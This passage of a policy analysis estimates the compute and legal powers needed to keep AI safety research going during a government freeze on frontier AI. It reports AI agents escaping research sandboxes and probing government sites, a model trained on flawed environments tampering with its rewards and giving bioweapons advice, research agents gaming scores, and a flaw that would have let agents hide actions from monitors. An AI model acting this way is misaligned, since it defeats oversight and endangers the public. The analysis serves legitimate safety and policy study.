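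OpenAI could end the pause only after it had fixed the gap and retested its defences, and it needed its models to do this. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, as ANI reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own services, some of which let them reach the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company used its strongest models for this work, so in effect it exempted the safety research it needed most from the pause.

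RL training resumed on 1 October. The 11 days in ANI's headline seem to start from the original incident. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the decision to halt development came hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September, so the wider pause may have lasted only about six days. OpenAI expects to have to pause again.

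These pauses are only a partial guide to a government freeze, because the companies could make an exception whenever they needed one. Under a government order, researchers would need an exemption written in advance or an official who could approve their work quickly. Otherwise they might spend the first weeks waiting for permission to run a model.

### What each type of research uses

Studying a finished model's internals takes little computation but a lot of memory. Suppose a team records one layer's activity while Mistral Large 4 reads 10,000 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each. At two FLOP per weight per token, the calculation takes about 150 GPU-hours at 40% of peak speed. But the model occupies 16 chips for as long as the team needs it, which comes to 5,400 GPU-hours over two weeks. Teams could split those GPU-hours by sharing one copy of the model, as researchers already do on the National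 Deep Inference Fabric.

Continuous monitoring needs more compute because it never stops. OpenAI's new system checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored, though the figure varies widely between jobs.

The smallest fine-tuning experiments take minutes. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested ways to train ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), out of open-weight models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. AI agents proposed the methods, and each method got about 30 minutes on one H200, an Nvidia chip about as fast as an H100 but with more memory. Training with all 1,601 methods would therefore take about 800 GPU-hours,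 and testing the results might double that.

The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on benchmarks that the agents had never seen. But the agents needed several benchmarks to work from. When a team of agents tried to improve a model's score on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), its best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score. The same method gained 2% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third.

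Fine-tuning a frontier model takes much more compute. Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real RL environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its sandbox, tampered with its own rewards and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic doesn't report how much compute this took. If the model had a trillion weights and made 1,000 attempts of 50,000 tokens in each environment, generating the attempts and training on them would take roughly 23,000 GPU-hours at the same 40% of peak speed. The real figure could be several times higher, because GPUs run less efficiently when generating text than when training.

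Testing a repair at this scale would take about as much compute. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best raised the early version's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The size of Opus 4.8 isn't public, but 256 chips are enough to fine-tune every weight of Mistral Large 4, and running that many for 60 hours would use about 15,000 GPU-hours.

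Researchers train small models from scratch to learn how training data affects a model's later behaviour. Training one model with 7 billion weights on 500 billion tokens takes about 15,000 GPU-hours, and a careful experiment needs many such models. The main data-poisoning experiment took about 175,000 GPU-hours.

AI agents acting as researchers need chips to run on, as well as chips for their experiments. Chen and colleagues ran five agents on each fault for up to 48 hours and paid about $4 an hour in API charges for each agent. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, $4 would rent 1.6 GPUs. An estimate based on memory is lower, because 16 chips can run Mistral Large 4 for between 14 and 53 agents at once, or 0.3 to 1.1 chips per agent. One GPU to run each agent, not counting its experiments, is a reasonable middle value.

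### A budget for 300 researchers

The following budget is based on H100-class chips and AI models the size of Mistral Large 4. It assumes 100 researchers who study model internals, 100 who fine-tune models, 50 who train small models and 50 who direct AI agents. The first two groups work in teams of four, and the third works in teams of five.

| Work | Assumptions | GPU-hours a year |
|---|---|---|
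| Studying internals | 25 teams, each with 16 chips for 2,000 hours | 800,000 |
| Small fine-tuning experiments | 100 researchers, each with 500 experiments of one GPU-hour | 50,000 |
| Large fine-tuning projects | 25 teams, each with two projects of 20,000 GPU-hours | 1,000,000 |
| Small models from scratch | 10 teams, each with two experiments of 175,000 GPU-hours | 3,500,000 |
| Failed runs and idle chips | Half of the four lines above | 2,675,000 |
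| AI agents | 250 agents running all year on 2.2 GPUs each | 4,818,000 |
| Total | | 12,843,000 |

Each agent has one GPU to run its model, one for experiments, and a fifth of a GPU for monitoring. The monitoring share is based on OpenAI's 20%. One GPU is enough for experiments like those of Chen and colleagues, in which an agent tried about 15 methods a day and each took up to an hour to train and test.

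The whole programme would keep about 1,470 GPUs running all year. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, this would cost $32 million. Paying the researchers would cost $90 million a year at $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid theirs. The programme would use about 4% of the compute used to train Grok 4, which is equivalent to about 350 million GPU-hours at 40% of peak speed.

If each of the 300 researchers directed 20 agents, there would be 6,000 agents instead of 250. With everything else unchanged, the total would rise to 124 million GPU-hours, or 14,100 GPUs running all year. If a tenth of those agents experimented on 16-chip models instead of small ones, the total would reach about 200 million GPU-hours. The budget for human researchers is therefore a poor guide to what a mostly automated programme would need.

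Larger models would also raise the total. With three trillion weights instead of one trillion, the first programme would need about 23 million GPU-hours and the one with 6,000 agents about 255 million, even if the agents still experimented only on small models.

The allowance of one GPU-hour for a small experiment may also be too low for the most important faults. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to appear only when a model works as an agent for days, so researchers would need many long runs to measure them. Suppose testing one method took 200 attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens each. Nearly all of those tokens would be earlier text already in the chips' cache, and the model would write only about 750,000 new ones per attempt. If 16 chips ran 14 attempts at a time, the test would take 15 batches of about five hours each, or about 1,200 GPU-hours, even at the highest speed the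 chips' memory allows. Testing 150 methods would take about as much compute as the main data-poisoning experiment.

Safety research might run short of people before it ran short of chips. If each agent proposed 15 methods a day, a researcher with 20 agents would receive 300. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of their agents' methods, mostly cases where an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. At that rate, about seven of the 300 would involve cheating. Automated monitors can flag such cases, but someone still has to act on the warning. During OpenAI's September incident, staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard.

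The programme's 6,000 agents are therefore closer to an upper limit on how many 300 people could usefully direct than to a forecast. A government could begin with five agents per researcher and add more as its monitoring improved. It would also need a model to run the agents. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 for their agents and other Claude models to audit the results, but a strict freeze would shut off all of these models.

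### Whether researchers need frontier weights

Researchers need the newest models if dangerous behaviour appears only in them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that some staff who used an unreleased model trained for long tasks saw new types of failure that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used those failures to build better evaluations. A researcher with only older models might not have known what to look for.

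But researchers with access to the weights may still miss a fault. After its own incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic had the weights, the training records and the engineers who built the models, so an outside team with only the weights would probably have missed the fault too.

Those who think open-weight models would be enough argue that these models are only slightly behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimated the gap at about four months in May 2026, and AISI estimated it at four to seven months in July, based on its cyber tests. Researchers can also use open-weight models without a developer's consent.

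A gap of a few months still matters when models improve quickly. By AISI's figure, the length of cyber tasks that models can manage doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind can manage tasks about 55% as long, and one seven months behind about 36%. The gap is presumably wider for unreleased models, like those involved in OpenAI's September incident and its trial of the long-running model.

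Researchers may be able to recreate some frontier faults in open-weight models. In Anthropic's experiment, the Opus-class model misbehaved more after its extra training in flawed environments than before it, and more than several of the company's public models. The environments therefore seem to have caused much of the behaviour, and similar training might produce it in an open-weight model. The experiment doesn't show whether a weaker model would respond the same way, and the 80 environments belong to Anthropic. A government could ask for the environments instead of the model's weights, since Anthropic would probably find them easier to hand over.

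There is also some evidence that repairs carry over from one model to another. The methods that Chen and colleagues found on small models still worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. But Mistral Large 4 is about 150 times as large as a model with 7 billion weights, so researchers would need to retest promising methods on much larger models.

Some problems lie in a developer's own systems, so researchers couldn't find them by studying an open-weight model or a copy of a closed one. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and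 Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. During a freeze, this kind of work would require access to the developer's site.

The value of open-weight models would also depend on which countries joined the freeze. If every country did, open-weight models would stop improving along with closed ones and would remain less capable. If only the United States did, Chinese developers could match the frozen American models within months. Researchers would then have open-weight models as capable as the closed ones, but the freeze would not have stopped the frontier from advancing.

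The case for using frontier weights is strongest for final checks. A government could start most of the programme on open-weight models straight away and ask developers for access only when a method was ready to test on a frontier model. If each check took about 15,000 GPU-hours, as in the estimate for the Opus 4.8 repair, 20 checks a year would use 300,000 GPU-hours, or a little over 2% of the budget. Developers might also agree more readily to 20 short tests than to providing a permanent copy of their weights.

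### Research that also advances capabilities

Some safety research makes AI both safer and more capable, so an exemption could let companies continue part of the work that the freeze was meant to stop. In the spring of 2026, for example, Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments for about a month. It flagged more than a tenth of those in use for problems ranging from cheating to broken tasks, and reinstated them only once they were fixed. A model trained on the repaired environments should cheat less, but it may also learn faster because it wastes less time on broken tasks.

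The same concern applies to the automated researchers. Chen and colleagues published their code, and someone could replace the safety benchmarks with tests of programming or mathematics. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, while testing the company's defences. Software companies can fix such a flaw once they know about it, but attackers could use the same kind of agent to find it.

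One reply is that the overlap is often small and researchers can measure it. In all ten main experiments by Chen and colleagues, the winning methods lowered the models' scores for following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. General knowledge scores stayed level or rose in eight experiments, and mathematics scores did so in seven. The repairs therefore brought no clear overall gain in ability, at least in small models.

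Chen and colleagues used tests to reject methods that made a model much less capable. Officials supervising a freeze could use the same tests to identify and stop any project that made its model much more capable. They would need larger tests, because the ones in the study could miss a change of about 10 points. They would also need to test for the abilities that had prompted the freeze, such as hacking.

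Supporters of an exemption can also argue that some leakage is acceptable. Developers couldn't use what they learned to build a more capable model until the freeze ended, but safety findings could immediately help with existing models. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because capability researchers get quicker feedback. A freeze that stopped most capability research but allowed safety research would still help alignment catch up. Companies might save up their discoveries and advance unusually fast afterwards, so governments would have to set conditions for restarting.

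Limiting compute would provide some protection against abuse. The whole budget for 300 researchers, if diverted, would provide only about 4% of the compute for a training run the size of Grok 4's, though the budget for 6,000 agents would provide more than a third. Improving an existing model through RL would take much less compute than either budget, so inspectors would also have to check what each project was training.

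## Where the compute would come from in a freeze

Governments own enough chips to start a programme of 300 safety researchers, but companies own most of the world's AI compute. A strict freeze would leave much of it idle. A government could start using its own machines within days. Getting access to rented cloud capacity could take days or months, depending on the contract, and getting access to a developer's frozen cluster would probably take months.

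### State and private capacity

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' share of the total performance of AI supercomputers rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest had mixed ownership, which includes private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government. The gap may be wider, because companies publish less about their machines than public owners do.

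Companies have kept building data centres. Epoch AI put the capacity of Colossus 2, xAI's newest, at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, more than any other AI data centre then operating. The table compares Colossus 2 with some of the largest public machines.

| Machine | Owner | AI chips | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US government | 64,000 | 39 |
| El Capitan | US government | 44,500 | 30 |
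| Frontier | US government | 38,000 | 25 |
| JUPITER | European Union and Germany | 24,000 | 16 |
| Isambard-AI | UK government | 5,448 | under 5 |
| Colossus 2 | xAI | about 470,000 (estimate) | 946 |

The estimate for Colossus 2 assumes 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. The power figures for the four largest public machines come from the Top500 ranking, which lists what a supercomputer draws during a benchmark rather than the most its site could supply. The comparison is therefore rough, but Colossus 2 has about eight times the power of all five public machines together.

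JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, is Europe's fastest supercomputer. It uses the same GH200 chips as Isambard-AI but has over four times as many, enough to run 1,500 copies of Mistral Large 4. Like the American machines, it mainly serves scientists.

Safety research would need very little of the private capacity. The 1,470 GPUs for 300 researchers would draw about 3 megawatts, or 0.3% of Colossus 2's capacity, and the 14,100 GPUs for the version with 6,000 AI agents would take 3%. A government could therefore ask a company for one hall of a data centre and leave the rest switched off.

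The number of private chips left idle would depend on what the freeze banned. If it banned only large training runs, companies could use the freed chips to serve more customers, and a safety team would have to compete with those customers for computing time. If it also banned running models, nearly all the chips would sit idle, but researchers would lose their API access at the same time.

In a freeze, testers and safety researchers could not use idle chips until someone had settled who could enter the buildings that house them, what work could be run and who would pay. The machines the state already operates would therefore matter most in the first weeks, even though they are a small part of the total compute.

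The table below compares the possible sources. The times are estimates based mainly on the COVID-19 consortium, OpenAI's pauses in 2026 and the installation of o3 on Venado.

| Source | Operator | Holder of the weights | Extra staff | Time before research starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State machines | University or national laboratory | The government, for open-weight models | A few engineers to install models | Days |
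| Contracted cloud | Cloud company | The government, on rented servers | Engineers to install and secure models | Days with a contract, one to three months without |
| Frozen private clusters | The developer or its data-centre supplier | The developer | Inspectors, guards and a research selection panel | One to seven months |

### Machines the state already runs

Neither the UK nor the US government would have to buy anything to run the 300-researcher programme. In the UK, the programme would take up 27% of Isambard-AI. In the United States, the director of Frontier's laboratory could set aside a tenth of the machine, which has 3,800 chips. That is more than twice as many as the programme needs, though they are slower than H100s.

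The operators could clear the necessary nodes within hours and give researchers accounts within a day or two. The operators know the machines but may never have split a trillion-parameter model across 16 chips, so each site would need a few engineers who have done it. The government could borrow these engineers from AISI or university teams.

Without preparation, engineers might need weeks to get an unfamiliar model running properly on Frontier's AMD chips or Aurora's Intel ones. The laboratories could avoid this delay by installing the best open-weight models now and adding better ones as they come out. They should also keep their own copies of the weights and supporting software, because a strict freeze might close the websites that distribute them. If its weights were still online, Mistral Large 4 would take about 14 minutes to download at 10 gigabits per second.

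Closed models would be much harder to run on government computers. Los Alamos already has a copy of o3, but every other closed model would need a new agreement with its developer and a sufficiently secure site. Researchers using government computers would therefore spend the first weeks working with open-weight models, which are enough for most small experiments and for running AI agents that write code or grade answers.

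Government supercomputers would run short of capacity if the programme relied heavily on agents. Running 6,000 agents would take 14,100 GPUs, which is 37% of Frontier's chips, 59% of JUPITER's, and more than twice as many as Isambard-AI has. The laboratories that host Frontier and JUPITER might release that many for a month but would find it hard to do so for a year.

### Cloud capacity under contract

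A government that already had a cloud contract could start more servers within hours if the provider had spare chips. The provider would maintain the hardware, while government engineers would install the model and control who could use it. Pilz and colleagues note that public bodies can use many private AI supercomputers through cloud contracts, so the 15% public share understates how much compute governments can use in ordinary times.

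Renting compute could become easier in a strict freeze. Cloud companies would lose their largest customers, the AI developers, and would probably accept a low price from anyone still allowed to run models. If the freeze covered only training, the developers would remain customers and prices might hardly fall.

The contract's wording would matter more than its price. Commercial contracts often excuse a supplier that can't deliver because of a government order, and a freeze is such an order. A contract written for a freeze would have to require the company to keep the government's servers running, bar it from reading the work on them, and let inspectors check that no other customer was using neighbouring servers for prohibited training. The freeze order would also need to exempt the company's staff while they maintained the machines.

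Negotiating those terms after a freeze began could take one to three months, and approval to handle sensitive data might take longer. A government could agree on the terms in advance and pay a company a retainer for the right to use its chips in an emergency. If the company accepted a tenth of the yearly rent as an annual retainer, keeping that right for ten years would cost as much as renting the chips for one.

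A cloud contract does little to get a government the weights of a closed model. Microsoft's cloud serves OpenAI's models, for example, but this doesn't entitle Microsoft to give the weights to a government tester. The developer would also have to agree. If it did, the government could study the model on servers that already held it, without having to move a copy.

### Frozen private clusters turned over to safety work

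A developer's own cluster would be the most useful source of compute. The weights, training records and software are already there, along with engineers who understand them. An outside team could study a frontier model there without sending its weights to a second site.

The developer would first stop its ordinary jobs and save the models. Its engineers would then give a group of chips its own network and storage, and inspectors would confirm that the group was separate from the rest. A panel with no ties to the company would choose the research projects. Outside researchers would work through supervised terminals, and guards would check that nobody left with a disk.

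Owners would be tempted to use the remaining chips. If the owner of a site like Colossus 2 secretly ran 5% of its chips for 90 days, those 23,500 chips would provide about 7 × 10^25 FLOP even at the speed of an H100, more than three times Epoch's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. But they would also draw about 47 megawatts, which inspectors could easily see on the site's electricity meter. Inspectors would find it harder to detect a company using the approved chips for unapproved training, because they would have to check each job.

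Checking would take inspectors who understand both AI training and security, and governments don't yet employ many such people. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five full-time staff, allowing for leave. Four such posts at each of five developers would take 100 people.

OpenAI's move to more secure environments in 2026 was still unfinished after about a month, even though the company owned the machines and had strong reasons to hurry. Installing o3 on Venado took seven months. A government taking over part of a frozen cluster would face the same technical problems while negotiating with an owner that might be suing it.

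The government could save much of that time by using the developer's staff under supervision. In a less strict arrangement, the company's own safety team would continue research on approved projects, with a few government inspectors present. This could start within days and would keep the most experienced researchers at work. But the company would still choose what outsiders learned, so the arrangement would be better suited to repairing its models than to judging independently whether the freeze should end.

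### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the US president broad power to direct private companies for national defence, which the government also takes to include disasters and other emergencies at home. According to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), the act lets the president require companies to put necessary government orders first, offer loans and incentives to increase production, and make voluntary agreements with industry.

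The act's most useful power for a freeze is in Title I, which lets the government put its orders first. An agency could order six months' use of 2,000 GPUs, and the cloud company would have to supply them before serving other customers. The government would pay, and the company would still own and operate the machines.

This falls short of seizing a data centre. The original act also let the government requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that Truman couldn't take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to put government staff in charge of Colossus 2 would probably need a new law.

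Presidents have long used the Defense Production Act, but there is no known case of one using it to direct a company's computing capacity. The nearest precedent is the California energy crisis, when the Clinton and Bush administrations used it to make suppliers of electricity and natural gas keep serving the state's utilities. Those orders covered a continuing service, as an order for computing would, rather than a delivery of goods. President Biden used the act for AI in 2023, but only to require developers to report on their training, safety tests and handling of model weights. His order has since been revoked.

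In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to go much further and use the act to override limits in Anthropic's contract, which barred the military from using the company's Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. By the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the threat, Lawfare reported, and had instead designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

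The law professor Alan Rozenshtein analysed the threat in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), part of which was reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026). He thinks that what the Act allows depends on exactly what the government demands. It might ask for the existing model without the contract's restrictions, or order the company to retrain the model without its safeguards, which he considers more extreme. He finds that the Act's compulsory powers, which Congress designed for steel mills and tank factories, are an awkward fit for a dispute about AI safeguards.

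The same distinction would apply in a freeze. An order for chips would be the easiest to defend, since cloud companies already rent them out. An order for a copy of a closed model's weights would be harder to defend, because developers don't normally sell them. Safety researchers often need a model that doesn't refuse requests, so a government might also want the developer to train the refusals out of its model. Ordering that would come close to Rozenshtein's extreme case. An agency that asked only for chips and fine-tuned an open-weight model itself would avoid the most contested questions.

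Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, raises a more ambitious use. The president might be able to control the distribution of enough compute to stop frontier training outside a government project, without formally nationalising a company. She adds that experts dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The act also requires the president to find that a material is scarce before controlling its general distribution. That finding would be hard to justify during a strict freeze, when hundreds of thousands of chips would be switched off.

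The Defense Production Act may be about to lapse, if it hasn't already. Rozenshtein says its latest extension ends in September 2026. A stopgap law extended various expiring powers until 11 December, but National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) mentions only one of them, a fee on chemicals. The administration was still steering the act's funds to energy projects in late October, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). That is weak evidence that Title I, the power to compel companies, is still in force, because an agency can sometimes keep spending money after the related power has expired. A plan for a freeze shouldn't depend on a law that Congress has to keep renewing.

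### Powers in Britain and the European Union

The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is broader in that it lets ministers requisition property. They can make emergency regulations if an emergency has happened or is about to happen, the need is urgent and existing law isn't enough. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Ministers could argue that a dangerous AI system met this test, but if a freeze was meant to prevent a more distant risk, that risk might not count as an emergency that was "about to occur".

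Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. Thirty days would be long enough to secure some chips, but renewing the regulations every month would be awkward for a year-long research programme. The government didn't use these powers even for COVID-19, and passed a separate law instead.

British ministers could requisition only property in Britain. They might get the use of an American company's data centre near London, but not of model weights the company kept in the United States. The UK can therefore depend more on Isambard-AI and carefully worded cloud contracts than on emergency powers.

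The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it. That access could help with testing, but the Act doesn't entitle the Commission to take over a company's chips.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to stop their models, cut off users and shut the systems down. After a serious incident, the homeland security secretary could order a company to do any of these.

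The bill mentions computing power in only two places. One is the test for which models it covers. A covered model must have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices, and must have earned its company at least $500 million in the previous year. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, $100 million buys 40 million GPU-hours, or about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% of peak speed. That is nearly three times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 and about a ninth of its estimate for Grok 4.

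The other mention is about measures milder than a shutdown. When writing its rules, the department would have to consider requiring companies to be able to reduce the compute allocated to a model, slow its output, disable one of its abilities or return users to an earlier version.

Under an emergency order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records. This would help research because investigators could later study the model that caused the incident. But the weights would stay with the company. Federal officials could inspect the site to check that it had obeyed, but Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says they would get no direct access to its servers. The bill also wouldn't make the idle chips available to anyone else.

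The bill exempts organisations that run or provide a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A university could therefore keep studying an open-weight model on a public machine while a company's commercial service was down. The exemption would be less helpful to a researcher who depended on that service.

The power is also narrower than a general freeze. An order would apply to one company after one incident, and the listed actions concern running a model and giving people access to it, not training its successor. The incident must happen outside a structured test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model, so the attack that prompted the bill might not have triggered its powers.

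The department could act quickly, though. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and would have to obey in the meantime, or pay up to $20 million a day. The secretary would work through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose budget the president wants to cut, so the agency might struggle to find enough inspectors.

At the end of November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in early January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. His position will be stronger in the new Congress. House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus, and according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the midterm elections gave Democrats majorities of at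 least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump, who has called the danger of an AI takeover a "hoax", could veto the bill.

The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, comes closer to authorising a freeze. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would also create a senior AI security official who could license independent organisations to assess developers. WLRN mentions audits and penalties but no plan for using a suspended company's machines. Lawmakers could add one to either bill, for example by requiring the company to rent a small share of its idle chips to approved researchers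 at cost.

### Proposals for keeping research going

*A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposes that the government build its own data centres. It sorts AI development by risk. Companies could do low-risk work freely but would have to disclose medium-risk work and submit it to audits. The most dangerous training would take place only in secure, government-owned data centres without outside network connections, where the leading developers would have to cooperate on safety under officials from the Department of Energy or another civilian agency.

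Some of the proposed data centres would be top secret, but the others would mainly support interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Outside scientists could examine large models there with far more computing than NAIRR offers. FAI suggests spending several billion dollars. At the $81,000 per GPU that MITRE's sandbox cost, $3 billion would buy about 37,000 GPUs, more than twice the number the 6,000-agent programme would need.

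But FAI explicitly rejects a pause. It wants the government to train models far more powerful than companies could justify commercially, to learn about their dangers years earlier. The data centres would be useful in a freeze, but the freeze would prohibit the training FAI proposes for them.

Hastings-Woodhouse starts from a similar scenario, in which the US government has brought the development of human-level AI into one project. She doesn't take a position on whether it should. Under her plan, technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause, and the project would have to present positive evidence of safety before moving to its next stage. She also wants a research agenda, prepared in advance, for using AI systems to improve safety as well as capabilities, with firm limits on what those systems may do. A government taking over private chips could use the same rules even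 if it never trained a frontier model.

Haydn Belfield (2025) proposes four institutions. National regulators would set rules based on training compute, and an International AI Agency would monitor the regulators. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without certified regulation couldn't import advanced chips. The fourth institution is a public-private partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. The partnership is best suited to host research in a freeze, because it would already have shared machines, models and staff from several countries. The other three would control access to chips and inspect their use, but wouldn't provide researchers with any.

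The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, published a draft agreement for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of Epoch's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, and would monitor large groups of chips. People could keep using existing AI applications that were judged safe.

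Much of today's safety research would fit under that limit. For example, the main data-poisoning experiment by Souly, Rando and colleagues used about a quarter as much compute in total. Researchers would also keep API access to many current models. But MIRI's draft would also restrict research that could lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Those restrictions might well cover work on automated AI researchers, even if it was meant for safety.

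None of these plans explains in detail how safety researchers would get access to a frozen company's machines. FAI and Belfield propose new institutions, which would take years to build, and MIRI focuses mainly on stopping dangerous work. A government could arrange access in advance by having each large developer sign a short agreement that specifies a group of chips, who could use them and the rent.

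### Cost and ageing hardware

A machine kept only for emergencies would be poor value. Buying 1,470 GPUs at MITRE's cost per chip would take about $119 million. If they lasted five years, the cost would be $24 million a year before electricity and staff, not much less than the $32 million a year it would cost to rent the same number continuously. The government would pay this whether or not a freeze happened, and by the fifth year the chips might be too slow or have too little memory for the newest models.

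The government could avoid leaving these machines idle by letting AISI or CAISI use them for testing in ordinary times and giving scientists the remaining hours, on condition that the operator could pause their work. It would then be paying for the right to interrupt, which costs far less than a dedicated machine. The age of the chips also matters less once a worldwide freeze begins, because models stop growing, so chips that could run the best model on the first day can still run it a year later.

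Private owners would lose much more. At $81,000 per GPU, the 470,000 chips estimated for Colossus 2 would be worth about $38 billion, and over a five-year life they would lose roughly $21 million of value a day. Developers would press hard for an early end to the freeze or for compensation. Rent from safety research would offset little of the loss, since the research would need only a few per cent of such a site. A freeze that let companies keep serving existing models would be much easier to sustain financially, but it would not help if those models were the danger.

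### Concentration of power

A state that could take over both chips and models would gain a great deal of power, and if it obtained a frontier model for safety research, it might be tempted to use it for other purposes. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have already turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention by stretching the meaning of national defence. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but it was still prepared to threaten emergency powers to remove the company's restrictions on them.

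FAI makes the opposite argument, presenting public data centres as a hedge against "runaway corporate power". It has a point, since a few companies would otherwise control both the models and most of the evidence about their safety. But moving that control to a single government agency would still leave it concentrated.

The safeguards Hastings-Woodhouse proposes are a better reply: a board of technical experts with legal power to block major decisions, an audit team separate from the people managing the risks, protection for whistleblowers, and a representative who passes on staff objections anonymously. A president could still appoint loyalists to the board. Spreading the research across many universities and laboratories would add protection, because hundreds of researchers would know what the computers were being used for.

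If every chip ran at the speed of an H100, 14,100 GPUs would need almost three years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, while all 470,000 chips at Colossus 2 would need about a month. This is a strong reason to take only one hall and to write that limit into the order.

### Safety work as cover for a race

Other countries might suspect, with some reason, that a government was using a freeze to catch up with its own companies or to overtake a rival. FAI openly wants the state to build the most powerful models, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 2024 report in which a US congressional commission on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI. If the US kept confiscated models in a secret, air-gapped data centre, the Chinese government would struggle to tell whether staff there were repairing the models or improving them.

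FAI argues that it is better to test dangerous models under controlled conditions than to discover them in the market. If making them safe proves extremely hard, FAI expects the project to provide solid evidence for shutting it down. This argument might justify a state project while private development continued, but it is a poor one during an international freeze, because every other government could use it to justify a secret project of its own.

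Governments could reduce the suspicion by doing the research in places that others can inspect. Most of it could run on open-weight models at universities, with published results and a fixed limit on computing. The smaller share of work, on closed models, could run in data centres under shared control, where foreign inspectors would check how much computing each project used without seeing the weights. Inspectors can't yet do this reliably, and Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dedicated team to develop the technology. Until it works, a government that wants others to trust its freeze may have to limit its own safety researchers to less computing than they could put to good use.
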